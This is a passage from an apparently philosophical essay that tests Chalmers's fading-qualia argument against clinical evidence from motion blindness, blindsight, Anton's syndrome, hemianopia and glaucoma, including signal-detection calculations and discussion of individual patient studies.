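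L.M. could still see some movement, mainly when it was slow. In one experiment, a target moved at speeds from 2 to 20 degrees per second, and she reported whether she saw it move. At higher speeds she answered "yes" less often and "no" more often, and sometimes she was unsure. These answers don't show whether faster targets looked less clearly in motion or whether she saw their motion less often.

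In another test, a target disappeared behind a mask and she pressed a key when she thought it had reached a marker. Her timing was reasonable at low speeds but failed above about 6 degrees per second, both in 1982 and in 1990. She could follow a target with her eyes at 4 degrees per second but did much worse at 8. She saw motion better near the centre of her gaze. Far from the centre, she could only tell a moving target from a stationary one.

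L.M. could perceive only some aspects of more complicated movement. When shown film of an actor in the dark with small lights on the joints, she could recognise from the moving dots that someone was walking or jumping. But she could not report which way the figure was going, and adding a few stationary dots made it hard for her to recognise the figure.

The anatomy makes it doubtful that L.M. kept some motion vision because part of her motion centre survived. Zihl and Heywood think that her lesion destroyed V5, the main motion area, on both sides, along with most of the other areas that process motion. They suggest that she saw slow movement with intact areas on the underside of the brain. In *Akinetopsia*, Browne, Krabbendam and Blom (2025) suggest instead that she relied on V1 and its neighbour V2, where about 10 percent of neurons respond to a particular direction of movement. On either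 account, L.M. may have lost all of V5's contribution while keeping that of other areas.

Patients with less damage are better evidence that motion vision comes in degrees. Several studies that Zihl and Heywood summarise found that people with damage on one side of the brain had raised thresholds for judging the speed or direction of movement, in some cases specifically in the opposite half of the visual field. These patients could see motion, but they needed a stronger signal. In a study of 57 stroke patients, 77 percent had impaired motion vision, and the type of impairment varied. Browne and colleagues found 25 clinical cases of motion blindness in the literature, of which 11 affected the whole visual field and 3 affected only half of it. Most of the rest were not described in enough detail to tell.

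### Sight within damaged areas and its return

Some people regain sight after damage to the visual cortex, and the order in which their visual abilities return might show how far those abilities can be separated. Hadid and Lepore report that only a small minority recover without treatment, and that this recovery can happen within the first six months.

George Riddoch's 1917 study of soldiers is the best-known early evidence. In nine of ten men with wounds at the back of the brain, he found parts of the visual field where they could see movement but not form or colour. The blind area was often smaller when he tested it with a moving object than with a stationary one. In Germany, Walther Poppelreuter also reported areas with this kind of partial sight. Such findings would fit a recovery in which motion returns before form and colour, but they do not establish that order, because they show which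 abilities were present at one time, not when each returned.

Riddoch's observations do not establish that his patients' motion vision was intact. He moved the test object back and forth by hand and asked whether the patient was immediately conscious of something moving. Zihl and Heywood point out that moving objects are generally easier to detect than stationary ones, and that the same difference occurs when something presses on the optic nerve, and sometimes in healthy people. Riddoch's patients may have had weak sight of every kind and noticed only the most conspicuous objects.

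A more recent patient gave a fuller description of what such sight is like. *Neural patterns of conscious visual awareness in the Riddoch syndrome* concerns S.T., a man in his early fifties who lost much of the right half of his visual field after a stroke. In the laboratory, he could not detect stationary bright dots in the blind area, but he saw the same dots when they moved at 10 degrees per second. He said that he saw shapes and colours there as a "flickering smudge". His experience seems to have been degraded, and not just missing from a patch. (Other patients respond correctly to objects in a blind area while denying that they see anything, which makes it harder to tell when some experience has returned.)

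### Slow degeneration of the visual cortex

Posterior cortical atrophy is a slow degeneration of the back of the brain, usually caused by Alzheimer's disease. It is the closest thing in the cortex to glaucoma, because neurons die over years and doctors can test the same person repeatedly.

Frank Benson and colleagues described posterior cortical atrophy in 1988. According to *Visual Dysfunction in Posterior Cortical Atrophy*, the visual disorder remained the main impairment throughout the illness, while problems with language and memory stayed fairly mild until very late. Patients commonly had trouble taking in more than one object at a time, reaching accurately for things, reading and recognising objects. Four of the 25 people with motion blindness in the review by Browne and colleagues had this disease, and their symptoms worsened.

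Less is known about blind areas in the visual field. *Homonymous hemianopia in posterior cortical atrophy* notes that until recently, most accounts left out patients with field defects, did not mention whether patients had them, or explained them away. Researchers may therefore have missed some of the patients most useful for comparison with glaucoma.

*Longitudinal neuroanatomical and cognitive progression of posterior cortical atrophy* followed a larger group of 117 people with the condition, who had up to six yearly rounds of brain scans and cognitive tests. The researchers used one kind of model to estimate how brain volumes and test performance change over time, and another to estimate the order in which they become abnormal.

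These methods are better suited to studying the course of a disease than to detecting single steps in the loss of sight. The first kind of model fits smooth curves to data from many people, so it would tend to hide a sudden drop in one patient. The second treats each measure as changing from normal to abnormal, so it would produce an ordered series of events even if every ability declined gradually. Many neurons can also die between annual visits. The disease is good evidence that visual abilities worsen over years as the cortex degenerates, but it does not rule out abrupt losses during that time.

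### Madame D.

Together, these patients suggest that sight consists of many separable abilities and that brain damage usually removes only part of each. Probably the hardest case for the second claim is a patient known as Madame D., who had two brain lesions at different times. *The anatomy of cerebral achromatopsia* reports no sign that she lost colour in half of her visual field after the first lesion, but after the second she lost colour across the whole field.

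On the usual account, Madame D.'s first lesion should have removed colour from one half of her visual field and the second lesion from the other half. The first loss may have gone unnoticed. *Assessing higher-order visual functions* warns that loss of colour in half the field often goes undetected unless a doctor tests for it specifically. The best test is to move a coloured object across the vertical midline, so that its colour suddenly stands out when it reaches the healthy half. If doctors missed such a loss, she lost colour in two stages.

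The other possibility is harder to reconcile with graded loss. The cortex left undamaged by the first lesion may have supported colour vision in both halves of the visual field until the second lesion destroyed it. Her colour vision would then have survived one substantial loss of neurons and disappeared with the next, which would not be expected if each loss removed a proportional share of the ability.

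It would still fall well short of a sudden disappearance during replacement. A lesion kills a great many neurons, so examining her before and after the second lesion could not have shown whether her colour vision declined a little as each neuron died or stopped when a single neuron died.

### The limits of lesion size

The same difficulty applies to the cases of L.M. and M.S., whose lesions were large. The evidence for graded loss is strongest for position in the visual field, where small lesions with small effects are common. It is weaker for colour and motion, where most of it comes from people with intermediate levels of ability.

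Intermediate levels of ability count against the idea that colour or motion vision is either on or off. But each patient usually provides only one point on the curve relating neurons to ability, and different patients may not share the same curve. Ribeiro and colleagues note that even V1 varies considerably in size and layout between healthy people. A patient with a larger lesion may keep more colour vision than one with a smaller lesion because of where the damage lies, or because their brains differed before the damage.

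Lesions also rarely match the area researchers want to study. In 1905, the anatomist Alfred Walter Campbell wrote that it was almost impossible for natural damage to be confined to one part of the cortex. Lesions usually include neighbouring areas and the fibres that connect distant areas. Severing a bundle of fibres may stop many living neurons from contributing to an ability, so even an exact count of dead neurons would understate the damage. Zihl and Heywood conclude that patients generally lose several visual abilities together.

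Doctors are also more likely to publish a dramatic case than a mild one. Someone who loses all colour vision will probably go to a specialist, but someone who has slight trouble with shades of blue may never mention it. The published cases therefore probably exaggerate how often people lose a whole ability, which makes it more impressive that most of Bouvier and Engel's patients kept some colour vision. They probably also exaggerate how cleanly abilities separate, because researchers value patients like L.M. for having lost one ability and little else.

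Experimenters can choose which part of the brain to disrupt, but they have not yet disrupted people's visual cortex one neuron at a time. Browne and colleagues found reports of 27 people who became motion-blind when researchers stimulated V5, mostly with magnetic pulses through the skull. The effect began and ended quickly, much like the blinking that Chalmers imagined. However, a magnetic pulse disrupts many neurons at once, so it cannot show whether motion vision would stop if only one failed.

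## Is blindsight unconscious, or weak conscious vision?

Some people with damage to V1 do better than chance when asked to guess where a light appeared in the blind part of their visual field, or which way a line there tilted, even though they deny seeing the light or the line. This is called blindsight, and researchers have argued for decades about whether these patients have any visual experience of what they respond to.

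The answer affects what blindsight can show about gradual loss. If the patients experience nothing, brain damage can remove all experience of an object before it removes all ability to respond to it. If they see the object very weakly, blindsight is a stage between normal sight and blindness, as graded loss predicts.

### The first patients

Werth (2022), in *A Scientific Approach to Conscious Experience, Introspection, and Unconscious Processing*, credits the first demonstration of blindsight to Pöppel, Held and Frost in 1973. Their patients said they saw nothing in the part of the visual field affected by brain damage. But when the researchers asked them to guess where a light had been, they could direct their eyes towards the right place.

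In 1974, Lawrence Weiskrantz and colleagues reported on a man known as DB, who was blind in the left half of his visual field. By guessing, he could distinguish lines at different angles and tell an X from an O. Weiskrantz later concluded that DB could not perceive shapes. When two figures contained lines at the same angles, DB did no better than chance, and he could not tell a triangle with straight sides from one with curved sides.

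In 99 percent of 290 trials, a patient known as HU correctly guessed whether a light was present in his blind field, although he insisted he never saw it. Researchers then showed him lights either at that location or at another where he had shown no ability to respond. They told him to say "weak" if he had even the faintest idea that he could detect the light, and "no" otherwise. Only 61 percent of his 300 answers matched the location, when chance would give 50 percent. He seems to have had little sense of when his guesses would succeed.

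Weiskrantz distinguished two types of blindsight. In type 1, the patient reports no awareness of any kind. In type 2, the patient has a feeling that something happened but says it was not like seeing. The same patient can show both types. *Have I Been Touched?* (Cirillo, Zavattaro and colleagues, 2024) describes work in which Weiskrantz and colleagues moved one patient from type 1 to type 2 by changing the stimulus. It also reports a similar condition in touch. A woman who had lost all feeling on one side of her body after a stroke could still point to where someone had touched her. She said, "I do not feel anything and yet I go there with my finger."

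### GR and the four-point scale

In most early experiments, patients could answer only "yes" or "no" when asked whether they had seen something. Someone with a very faint impression might reasonably say "no". Researchers therefore developed the Perceptual Awareness Scale. They showed healthy people shapes for 16 to 192 milliseconds and let them choose how to grade the clarity of what they saw. The participants generally settled on four levels: not seen, a weak glimpse, an almost clear image and a clear image.

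Overgaard, Fehl and colleagues (2008), in *Seeing without Seeing?*, were the first to use the scale with a blindsight patient. The patient, GR, was a 31-year-old woman who had lost tissue in her left occipital cortex after a haemorrhage and was blind in the upper right quarter of her visual field. In each trial, a triangle, circle or square appeared briefly. GR reported whether she had seen it and then said which shape it was, guessing if necessary. The analysis covered 33 trials in the blind area and 33 in the matching healthy area.

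When asked to answer yes or no, GR said she had seen 7 of the 33 shapes shown in her blind area. She correctly identified 6 of those 7, and 12 of the 26 she said she had not seen. Overgaard and colleagues found no significant relationship between seeing a shape and identifying it, and concluded that she had blindsight.

These numbers are weak evidence for that conclusion. With three shapes to choose from, guessing would produce about 9 correct answers in 26, and 12 or more about one time in eight. GR also correctly identified 86 percent of the shapes she said she saw and only 46 percent of the others, a large difference that a test on 33 trials could easily fail to confirm.

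When GR used the four-point scale instead, her answers were more accurate when her experience was clearer, in the blind area as in the healthy one. Counting only "clear image" as seen almost reproduced her yes/no results. She had apparently been saying "no" to shapes she saw less than clearly.

### SL and the problem of the missing ability

Mazzi, Bagattini and Savazzi (2016), in *Blind-Sight vs. Degraded-Sight*, objected that GR had done too few trials and the shapes had appeared in 11 places and for three different durations. Her "unseen" shapes might have been mostly the brief ones in the worst places. They tested SL, a 45-year-old woman. A stroke had completely destroyed her left V1 more than five years earlier. Every stimulus appeared in the same place for 72 milliseconds, and SL chose between two answers about one feature, such as red or green.

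In the first experiment, she did 320 trials for each of five features and said after each one whether she had perceived the feature or guessed. In the second, she used the four-point scale and did 800 trials per feature: 320 with the original stimuli, 320 with stimuli meant to be too difficult for anyone, and 160 with no stimulus. The table shows how often she was right about the original stimuli, where chance is 50 percent.

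| Feature | First experiment: "guessed" | Scale: no experience | Scale: brief glimpse | Scale: almost clear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orientation | 57% | 55% | 53% | never reported |
| Colour | 60% | 50% | 51% | never reported |
| Contrast (light or dark grey) | 61% | too few trials | 66% | 77% |
| Direction of moving stripes | 53% | 53% | 48% | too few trials |
| Direction of a moving bar | 55% | 47% | 51% | never reported |

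In the first experiment, SL's guesses were significantly better than chance for every feature except the direction of moving stripes. When she rated her experience on the scale, only her judgements of contrast were significantly better than chance, and only when she reported some experience. Mazzi and colleagues concluded that she had degraded conscious vision rather than type 1 blindsight.

The results for contrast support them, since her accuracy rose with the clarity of her experience. But if SL had been guessing colours from faint experiences that she did not count as seeing, her accurate answers should have reappeared in the "brief glimpse" trials. Instead, her accuracy for colour fell to about 51 percent overall. Because she could no longer judge colour, the second experiment cannot show whether that ability had been conscious in the first experiment. For orientation, the change might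 only reflect the smaller number of trials in each category, because 55 percent is not much lower than 57.

The two experiments also used different questions. Someone can glimpse a patch and still have to guess its colour, so answering "guessed" in the first experiment did not mean denying all visual experience. This could explain much of the rise in reported awareness, from 11 percent of trials in the first experiment to 65 percent in the second.

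SL's glimpses depended on a stimulus being present. In the orientation trials, she reported a glimpse for about 60 percent of the original stimuli but only about 1 percent of the blanks. She could often tell that something had appeared without being able to say what it was.

### Larger groups

Garric and colleagues (2019) tested a group of patients with a five-step scale based on how such patients describe their sight. They added "I felt something" between uncertainty about having seen anything and "I saw something". *The nature of blindsight* (Derrien, Garric and colleagues, 2022) reports that most of the patients gave ratings that distinguished stimuli from blanks. Half of the group could do this but performed at chance when they had to choose between answers. The researchers call this "blindsense". It is roughly the reverse of type 1 blindsight, since these patients have a sensation but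 no measurable ability to use it. Derrien and colleagues note that the concept is still disputed.

If blindsense is real, some patients' loss of sight can't be placed on a single scale from clear to absent. Derrien and colleagues propose three scales, which measure whether patients sense something, whether the sensation is visual, and how well they can discriminate. A patient could fall much further on one scale than on another.

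Awareness and performance were more closely connected in a 2004 study of seven people with hemianopia. Only three could discriminate the moving stimuli, and only those three reported being aware of them.

### How a cautious patient can look blind

Signal detection theory can describe cases where someone can pick out a stimulus but denies seeing it. Suppose the amount of activity in the visual system, x, varies. When there is no stimulus, x follows a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A stimulus raises the mean to d′ (pronounced "d prime"), which is the patient's sensitivity. The patient says "seen" whenever x is above a level called the criterion.

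Take a patient with d′ = 1.5 and a criterion of 2.5. Let Φ(z) be the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. The chance that this patient reports a stimulus is

1 − Φ(2.5 − 1.5) = 1 − Φ(1) ≈ 0.16.

So the patient says "seen" on about 16 percent of trials with a stimulus, and on less than 1 percent of trials without one. Now the experimenter presents two intervals, one with a stimulus and one without, and asks which had the stimulus. The patient can simply choose the interval with more activity. The difference between the two values of x has a mean of 1.5 and a standard deviation of √2, so the chance of choosing correctly is

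Φ(1.5/√2) ≈ Φ(1.06) ≈ 0.86.

The patient is right about 86 percent of the time, and about 83 percent of the time even for pairs in which they would not have reported either interval as "seen". The same signal therefore produces apparent blindness in one test and good performance in the other. The only difference is that the first test requires the patient to set a criterion for saying "seen".

The model does not settle whether activity below the criterion is conscious. The figures would be the same whether the patient had a faint experience but did not count it as seeing, or had no experience and used an unconscious signal.

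### What caution explains

In *Blindsight Is Qualitatively Degraded Conscious Vision*, Phillips (2021) argues that blindsight is weak conscious vision. Much of his evidence comes from GY, who lost nearly all of V1 in his left hemisphere after a traffic accident at age eight. In one set of experiments, GY's criterion for saying "yes" was about two standard deviations stricter than a neutral one. The worked example uses a criterion 1.75 standard deviations stricter than neutral, so its numbers are fairly realistic.

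Caution would explain why instructions matter so much. GY hardly ever responded to lights in his blind field when Stoerig and Barth (2001) told him to press a button if he saw something, but he responded in large parts of it when they told him to press if he was aware of something. In another experiment, they told GY in advance where a black disc might appear. He identified the interval containing the disc in 97 or 98 percent of trials at two locations, and reported awareness in more than 60 percent of those trials.

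It could also explain why GY did badly when researchers asked him to say where a striped pattern had *not* appeared. With high-contrast patterns, he wrongly named the pattern's location 62 percent of the time, almost as often as he named it when asked to (64 percent). The researchers took this to show that he had no conscious information about the location. Phillips replies that GY may have named the location with the stronger signal, as usual, and planned to name a different one only if he was sure he had seen the pattern, which he rarely was.

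Phillips thinks blindsight is fainter than ordinary sight and also different in other ways. GY could name a patch as red or green almost perfectly when it appeared suddenly, but not when someone uncovered it slowly, so he may have responded to how much the patch stood out rather than to its colour. He has described moving objects as "a black shadow moving on a black background". If Phillips is right, GY has lost many of the contents of vision, such as colour and shape.

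### What caution does not explain

Michel and Lau (2021), in *Is Blindsight Possible Under Signal Detection Theory?*, accept that patients are aware of some stimuli, especially fast, high-contrast movement. But they argue that any vague awareness the patient GY had of faint objects that stayed still or moved slowly was too unspecific to explain how he told them apart.

Making the criterion stricter lowers the number of "yes" answers but leaves sensitivity (d′) unchanged. Researchers can therefore estimate d′ from a yes/no test and predict how well the patient should choose which of two intervals contained a stimulus. The prediction held for GY with moving stimuli, but with still ones he chose better than predicted, which a strict criterion alone cannot explain.

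Phillips suggests that GY's criterion was unstable. If a criterion varies from trial to trial with a standard deviation of s, the yes/no test will underestimate sensitivity, giving d′/√(1 + s²). With s = 1, a true sensitivity of 1.5 would be measured as 1.06. The test in which GY chose between two intervals would not be affected, because it needs no such criterion. The order of GY's answers gives this idea some support. Michel and Lau agree that the criterion may have varied, but suggest this was because GY had no experience of the objects to keep it steady. The same pattern of answers fits both accounts.

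The two camps also disagree about an experiment that used weaker stimuli on GY's good side to make him equally accurate on both sides. He reported awareness in 43 percent of trials on the good side and 3 percent on the blind side. General caution is unlikely to explain this difference, because he was just as willing to bet on his answers on the blind side. However, his high bets there predicted correct answers less well.

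Phillips answers that equal accuracy does not imply similar experience. A colour-blind driver and a driver with normal colour vision can both tell when a traffic light means stop, one by its position and the other by its colour. GY might have had an experience on his blind side that he could use, and even bet on, but did not think of as seeing. He once explained his confidence in a task by saying, "I imagined flicker, but I didn't actually see flicker." The reply is plausible, but it makes the theory hard to test, because almost any patient who denies seeing could then be said to have an unusual kind of sight.

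Michel and Lau propose that one criterion governs what a person says and another, a perceptual criterion, determines whether activity in the visual system produces any experience. They point out that neurons that respond to elephants probably fire now and then when there is no elephant, yet people do not have faint experiences of elephants when this happens. Blindsight could result from a perceptual criterion that has become too strict. Phillips prefers his own account because it needs only one kind of criterion, which is reasonable but not a strong argument, given evidence from mice that Michel and Lau cite. Manipulating neurons in V1 changed the animals' criterion unpredictably from one trial to the next, with little effect on their sensitivity, and this unpredictability makes a change of strategy unlikely.

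### Could the scale create the gradations?

Patients asked to rate their experience on a four-point scale may use all four points whether or not experience comes in degrees. In signal detection terms, a four-point scale has three criteria instead of the single criterion for a yes-or-no answer. A patient whose experience was either present or absent could still use the middle levels to express how confident they were.

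The wording of the scale makes this worse. Overgaard and colleagues explain "almost clear image" as "I think I know what was shown", and "weak glimpse" as having no idea what it was. People who think they know what they saw are usually right more often than people who have no idea, so some of the relationship between clarity and accuracy is built into the definitions. Mazzi and colleagues explained to SL that she should rate the clarity of her experience and not her confidence, but it is hard to know how well any patient can keep the two apart.

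The response options may also affect whether an experience counts as visual. Some of the patients who told Garric and colleagues that they "felt something" might have chosen "brief glimpse" if the scale hadn't included "felt something". GR discussed the scale with the researchers over many practice trials, which may have taught her to notice faint experiences or to describe her hunches as glimpses.

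Some evidence suggests that the gradations are not entirely a product of the scale. The healthy people who helped design it chose several levels without being told to, and SL's middle ratings for contrast went with middling accuracy. But the scale may still add some gradations, and a yes/no question would make even a smooth range of experience look all-or-none, so neither method can establish by itself how experience varies.

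### Either way, a gradual loss

If Phillips is right, blindsight is direct evidence that damage can leave a person with very poor visual experience. It might seem that Michel and Lau's view implies a sudden loss, because activity below the perceptual criterion produces no experience. That would be true of a single presentation of an object. It need not be true of the ability to see such objects, as the worked example shows if the criterion stays at 2.5 while damage gradually lowers sensitivity:

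| Sensitivity (d′) | Stimuli above the criterion | Correct choices between two intervals |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 93% | 99.8% |
| 3 | 69% | 98% |
| 2 | 31% | 92% |
| 1.5 | 16% | 86% |
| 1 | 7% | 76% |
| 0 | 0.6% | 50% |

If only stimuli above the criterion are conscious, the patient gradually experiences fewer of them as the signal weakens. Experience declines much sooner than the ability to choose correctly, so at some signal strengths the patient would perform well but experience little, which would look like type 1 blindsight. The example assumes that the criterion stays fixed and that sensitivity falls smoothly as neurons die. Nobody has tested either assumption by following a blindsight patient through increasing damage.

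Experience and signal strength could therefore be separable in blindsight and still decline together over most of their range. *Is Signal Strength a Confound in Consciousness Research?* makes a related point against Michel and Lau, who cite blindsight as a reason to treat consciousness and signal strength as separate. It compares consciousness and signal strength to height and bone length. Taller people generally have longer bones, so it would make little sense to study the effects of height while holding bone length fixed.

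Blindsight is also a poor match for Chalmers's Joe, who functions perfectly. Phillips cites measurements showing that blindsight patients are about a hundred times less sensitive to contrast than normal. If he is right that these patients have faint visual experience, then by denying it they also make the opposite mistake from Joe, who claims his experience is vivid when it isn't.

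## Do patients notice what they have lost?

Chalmers's argument against fading qualia imagines Joe, a person halfway through having his neurons replaced with silicon chips. If his qualia were fading, Joe would be badly wrong about his own experience, and Chalmers assumes that a rational, conscious person could not be that wrong. He regards it as an empirical fact that a conscious being with suitable concepts is capable of judging its experience reasonably well, though he does not claim that it always does so. Patients who lose much of their sight without noticing might be exceptions.

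### Denial of blindness

People who go blind because of damage to both occipital lobes sometimes insist that they can see. Neurologists call this Anton's syndrome, after Gabriel Anton, who described patients unaware of their blindness and deafness. It is a form of anosognosia, the failure to recognise a deficit caused by brain damage.

*Anton's syndrome due to cerebrovascular disease* (Maddula, Lutton and Keegan, 2009) describes an 83-year-old woman who had collapsed at home. A scan showed recent strokes at the back of both hemispheres. Her pupils still reacted to light, which suggested that the damage was in the brain, not the eyes. She walked into objects but maintained that she could see things around her. When someone asked about the doctor's tie, she quickly gave a wrong answer. At meals she felt for the cutlery on her tray and accepted help with eating, though she denied any trouble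 with her sight.

Towards the end of her stay, she asked a nurse to light some candles because the room felt dark. Maddula and colleagues take this as a sign that she had regained some perception of light. She may also have described her experience correctly and been wrong only in blaming the darkness on the room.

It is unclear what patients with Anton's syndrome experience. Maddula and colleagues list several possible explanations for why they deny being blind. Damage may disconnect the visual areas from the speech areas, so that patients produce answers without any visual information. A process that monitors visual signals may be faulty. Or signals from undamaged parts of the visual system may produce mental imagery that patients mistake for sight. If the imagery explanation is right, these patients do have visual experiences but are wrong about where they come from. An Anton's patient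 is a clear case of massive error about experience only if she has no visual experience and sincerely judges that she does.

The syndrome also has a partial form. *The "Altitudinal Anton's Syndrome"* (Carota, Bianchini and colleagues, 2013) describes a 69-year-old man who lost the upper half of his visual field after a stroke but denied any visual impairment. He made no deliberate response to objects in the blind half, but he reacted faster to an object in the lower half when an identical one had first appeared in the blind half. Carota and colleagues suggest that this kind of blindsight, along with damage to the right hemisphere, may be necessary for the denial. One patient is weak evidence for that, but the case raises the possibility that such patients base their claims to see on some remaining visual signal.

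### Are these patients rational?

Chalmers replies that people who deny their blindness are not fully rational, because their belief-forming mechanisms are impaired. He says that in such a system "anything goes", and it might equally believe that it is Napoleon. Joe, by contrast, talks sensibly, draws reasonable inferences and does not confabulate (invent answers without realising it). Chalmers therefore restricts his principle to rational beings whose cognitive mechanisms are unimpaired.

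Some evidence suggests that denial requires more than blindness. *Recurrent Bilateral Occipital Infarct with Cortical Blindness and Anton Syndrome* describes a 57-year-old man whose first strokes, in both occipital lobes, left him able to perceive only light. He did not deny this, but when he suddenly lost his sight again five years later, he developed Anton's syndrome. The woman with the candles had mild dementia, although her doctors did not think it affected the diagnosis. She had new evidence that she was blind whenever she walked into something, but she did not change her mind.

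Some patients deny one disability while recognising another, so they do not seem to have lost their reason in general. According to *The neurological implications of metacognition*, 10 to 18 percent of people whose recent stroke has weakened one side of the body have anosognosia (unawareness of a deficit), and damage to a limited area of the brain can cause it while sparing other cognitive functions. A study reported in Neuroscience News' *Unmasking Anosognosia* linked unawareness of visual deficits and unawareness of movement deficits to different brain networks.

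Chalmers could fairly reply that the patients' mechanisms for judging their own sight are impaired. But his argument would then depend mainly on whether Joe's mechanisms for judging his own experience are intact, rather than on whether Joe is generally rational. Joe's sensible conversation about other subjects would not settle whether those mechanisms are intact.

Losing information is different from failing to correct one's beliefs. *The ABCs of Anosognosia for Hemiplegia* describes a theory of why some people do not recognise that one side of their body is paralysed. On this theory, problems with sensation or attention can make the paralysis hard to notice, but whether the patient stays unaware depends on how badly the processes for checking beliefs are damaged. A fairer test of Chalmers's principle would use people who have lost sensory information but can still check their beliefs, as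 many people with hemianopia or glaucoma can.

### Unawareness of hemianopia

Estimates of how many people with hemianopia are unaware of it vary widely. *Adaptation to poststroke visual field loss*, a systematic review, reports that Celesia and colleagues found 62 percent of their patients unaware, while Baier and colleagues found that 19 percent failed to recognise the defect. In a study of 479 people with field loss, Rowe and colleagues found that 16 percent did not complain of the loss and 10.6 percent did not complain of any visual symptom.

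Differing definitions may explain some of the variation, because a patient who doesn't complain of a loss may still know about it. But even the lower figures are too high to dismiss. Celesia and colleagues thought the usual reason for unawareness was a failure to discover the deficit. They only occasionally blamed general cognitive impairment or severe neglect, a disorder in which patients fail to attend to one side. If they are right, many of these patients reason normally, and Chalmers's reply about blindness denial does not apply to them.

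These patients are still much less mistaken than Joe. A patient who does not know that she has lost the left half of her visual field may wrongly believe that her sight is normal, but she need not believe that she is seeing a particular vase on her left. Joe believes that he has vivid experience of the whole scene.

### What people with glaucoma see

Health websites often illustrate glaucoma with a photograph that has black patches or a black tunnel around the edge. In *How Does Glaucoma Look?*, Crabb, Smith and colleagues (2013) tested whether patients recognise their own vision in such pictures. They recruited 50 people aged 52 to 82 with glaucoma in both eyes and good central vision, and left out anyone with very advanced disease. In the better eye, average sensitivity was 7.3 decibels below normal for the patient's age, so a spot of light had to be roughly five times as bright as usual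 to be detected.

The patients looked at six versions of one outdoor scene on a computer screen, with both eyes open, and chose the one closest to how they perceived their vision loss. They could switch back and forth between the pictures, and the researchers did not explain how they differed.

| Version of the scene | Patients who chose it | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Blurred patches | 27 | 54% |
| Unchanged | 13 | 26% |
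| Missing patches | 8 | 16% |
| Tunnel with blurred edges | 2 | 4% |
| Black patches | 0 | 0% |
| Tunnel with black edges | 0 | 0% |

When the patients described their sight in their own words, ten used the word "missing", six used "blur" or a related form, only one used "black" and nobody used "tunnel". A result of zero among 50 patients is compatible with a true share of up to about 7 percent, so a few people with glaucoma may see black patches. In another study, 5 percent of people with severe damage near the centre of vision reported black patches.

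Patients who chose the unchanged picture had less damage on average, but the groups overlapped a great deal, and some people with similar field defects chose different pictures. So the size of a loss does not by itself determine whether a person notices it.

The picture test has a weakness because, as Crabb and colleagues point out, patients looked at the pictures with their own damaged sight. A patient whose sight blurs part of every scene will also see part of the unchanged photograph as blurred. That photograph might then look exactly like the patient's ordinary view, and patients could choose it even if they understood their own experience perfectly. The 26 percent who chose it are therefore not necessarily mistaken about their experience, although the researchers describe them as completely unaware of any effect on their vision.

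The choice of blurred patches is easier to interpret. Many patients evidently notice some decline in the quality of their sight, which bears on the earlier question of whether people with glaucoma whose sensitivity has fallen see things less clearly or just see fewer of them. However, *Effects of glaucoma on detection and discrimination of image blur* notes that people may use the word "blur" for several effects, including crowding by nearby objects. The patients' reports therefore do not show that their experience has become fainter in the way that Chalmers imagines Joe's has, but they suggest that people can often tell when their sight has deteriorated.

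The visual field test is also evidence of what patients claim to see, since it maps a blind patch wherever the patient did not press the button for a light. Crabb and colleagues required false-positive responses to stay below 15 percent. So patients who thought their sight was normal still failed to report lights in their damaged areas. Joe would press the button whenever he should, however little he experienced.

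### Why a gap does not look like a gap

Healthy people can observe how a gap in vision goes unnoticed. Each eye has a blind spot of about 5 by 7 degrees where the optic nerve leaves the retina. If a person closes one eye and moves a finger through the other eye's blind spot, part of the finger disappears, but they don't see a hole in the scene.

One explanation is filling-in, in which the visual system seems to extend the surrounding colour or pattern across the gap, so that a blind patch in front of a striped wall looks like more striped wall. Crabb and colleagues imitated this in their picture of missing patches by using software to replace part of a photograph with material matching its surroundings.

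Peli, Goldstein and Jung (2023), in *The Invisibility of Scotomas I*, propose instead that nothing replaces the missing part and that the scene around it closes up. Their computer simulation removes the content of a blind patch and draws the surrounding content together, which distorts nearby objects. Some patients do report distortions. Two people with small blind areas just to the right of where they were looking said that one of a person's shoulders looked thinner than the other. A line through the blind area also looked shorter to them than one on the opposite side, which filling-in would not obviously explain.

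Peli and colleagues treat their proposal as a hypothesis. It applies to blind patches surrounded by working vision, so it does not explain why people overlook hemianopia, in which the blind area reaches the edge of the visual field.

The two accounts imply different mistakes. If filling-in produces an experience of stripes, a patient who reports stripes is right about her experience, though she may be wrong about the wall. If the parts of the scene around the gap seem to join, she has no experience of the missing part and makes no claim about it, though she may misjudge the width of a shoulder. Neither account requires her to believe she is having a vivid experience when she isn't.

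### Discovering a loss

In his 1990 paper *Unawareness of visual and sensorimotor defects*, the neurologist Levine hypothesised that people do not feel a sensory loss immediately but have to discover it. The idea is plausible because losing an experience is different from experiencing its absence. A man who loses sight on his left does not see darkness there, just as nobody sees darkness behind their own head. He may realise what has happened only after repeatedly bumping into door frames, or when a doctor shows him a map of his visual field.

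On this view, discovering a loss takes memory and reasoning. The man has to remember his mistakes, notice that they all happen on the left and conclude that his sight is causing them. The study that Neuroscience News describes is at least consistent with this. It found a shared network, besides the separate ones for visual and motor unawareness, that converged on the hippocampus and the precuneus, two areas associated with memory.

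People with glaucoma also seem to learn about their loss partly through everyday difficulties. Many of the patients Crabb and colleagues interviewed became more aware of it at night, and they often mentioned trouble finding the cursor on a computer screen. Healthy people also overlook limits in their vision. Peli and colleagues note that people casually perceive their whole visual field as sharp, although sensitivity to contrast decreases with distance from the point of gaze. Anyone can check this by staring at one word on a page and trying to read another several lines below.

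People who reason normally can overlook a gap, but they can also correct their judgement by testing themselves. Joe cannot correct his, but this difference gives Chalmers little support if Levine is right that patients correct themselves largely by noticing what they fail to do. Joe never fails at anything. He finds the cursor, reads every word and describes the uniforms accurately, so he has none of the evidence that tells a patient with hemianopia that something is wrong. The fact that patients can discover their losses therefore gives little reason to think that Joe could discover his.

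However, Levine's proposal does not make Joe's mistake easy to believe, because it most naturally explains why people overlook an area where they have no experience at all. Joe still has a washed-out experience of the uniforms, and he is attending to them when he calls them brilliant. A closer clinical parallel would be a patient who reasoned normally but kept describing their experience as vivid after it had become pale everywhere.

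### Is Joe's introspection working?

According to Mogensen, Block objected in 2023 that Joe's introspection is misfiring even though he is functionally identical to a healthy person. That is possible if experience depends on something besides function, because only one of two functionally identical people might then judge his experience correctly.

Block and Chalmers disagree in the way a driver and a mechanic might disagree about a fuel gauge. If the sensor in a car's tank kept signaling "full" while the fuel ran out, a mechanic who tested only the dashboard gauge would find that it responded properly to every signal, but the driver could reasonably say that it was wrong. Chalmers assesses Joe's introspection much as the mechanic assesses the gauge, and Block assesses it as the driver does. The comparison is imperfect because the mechanic could find the faulty sensor with further tests,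 whereas no part of Joe's brain sends the wrong signal.

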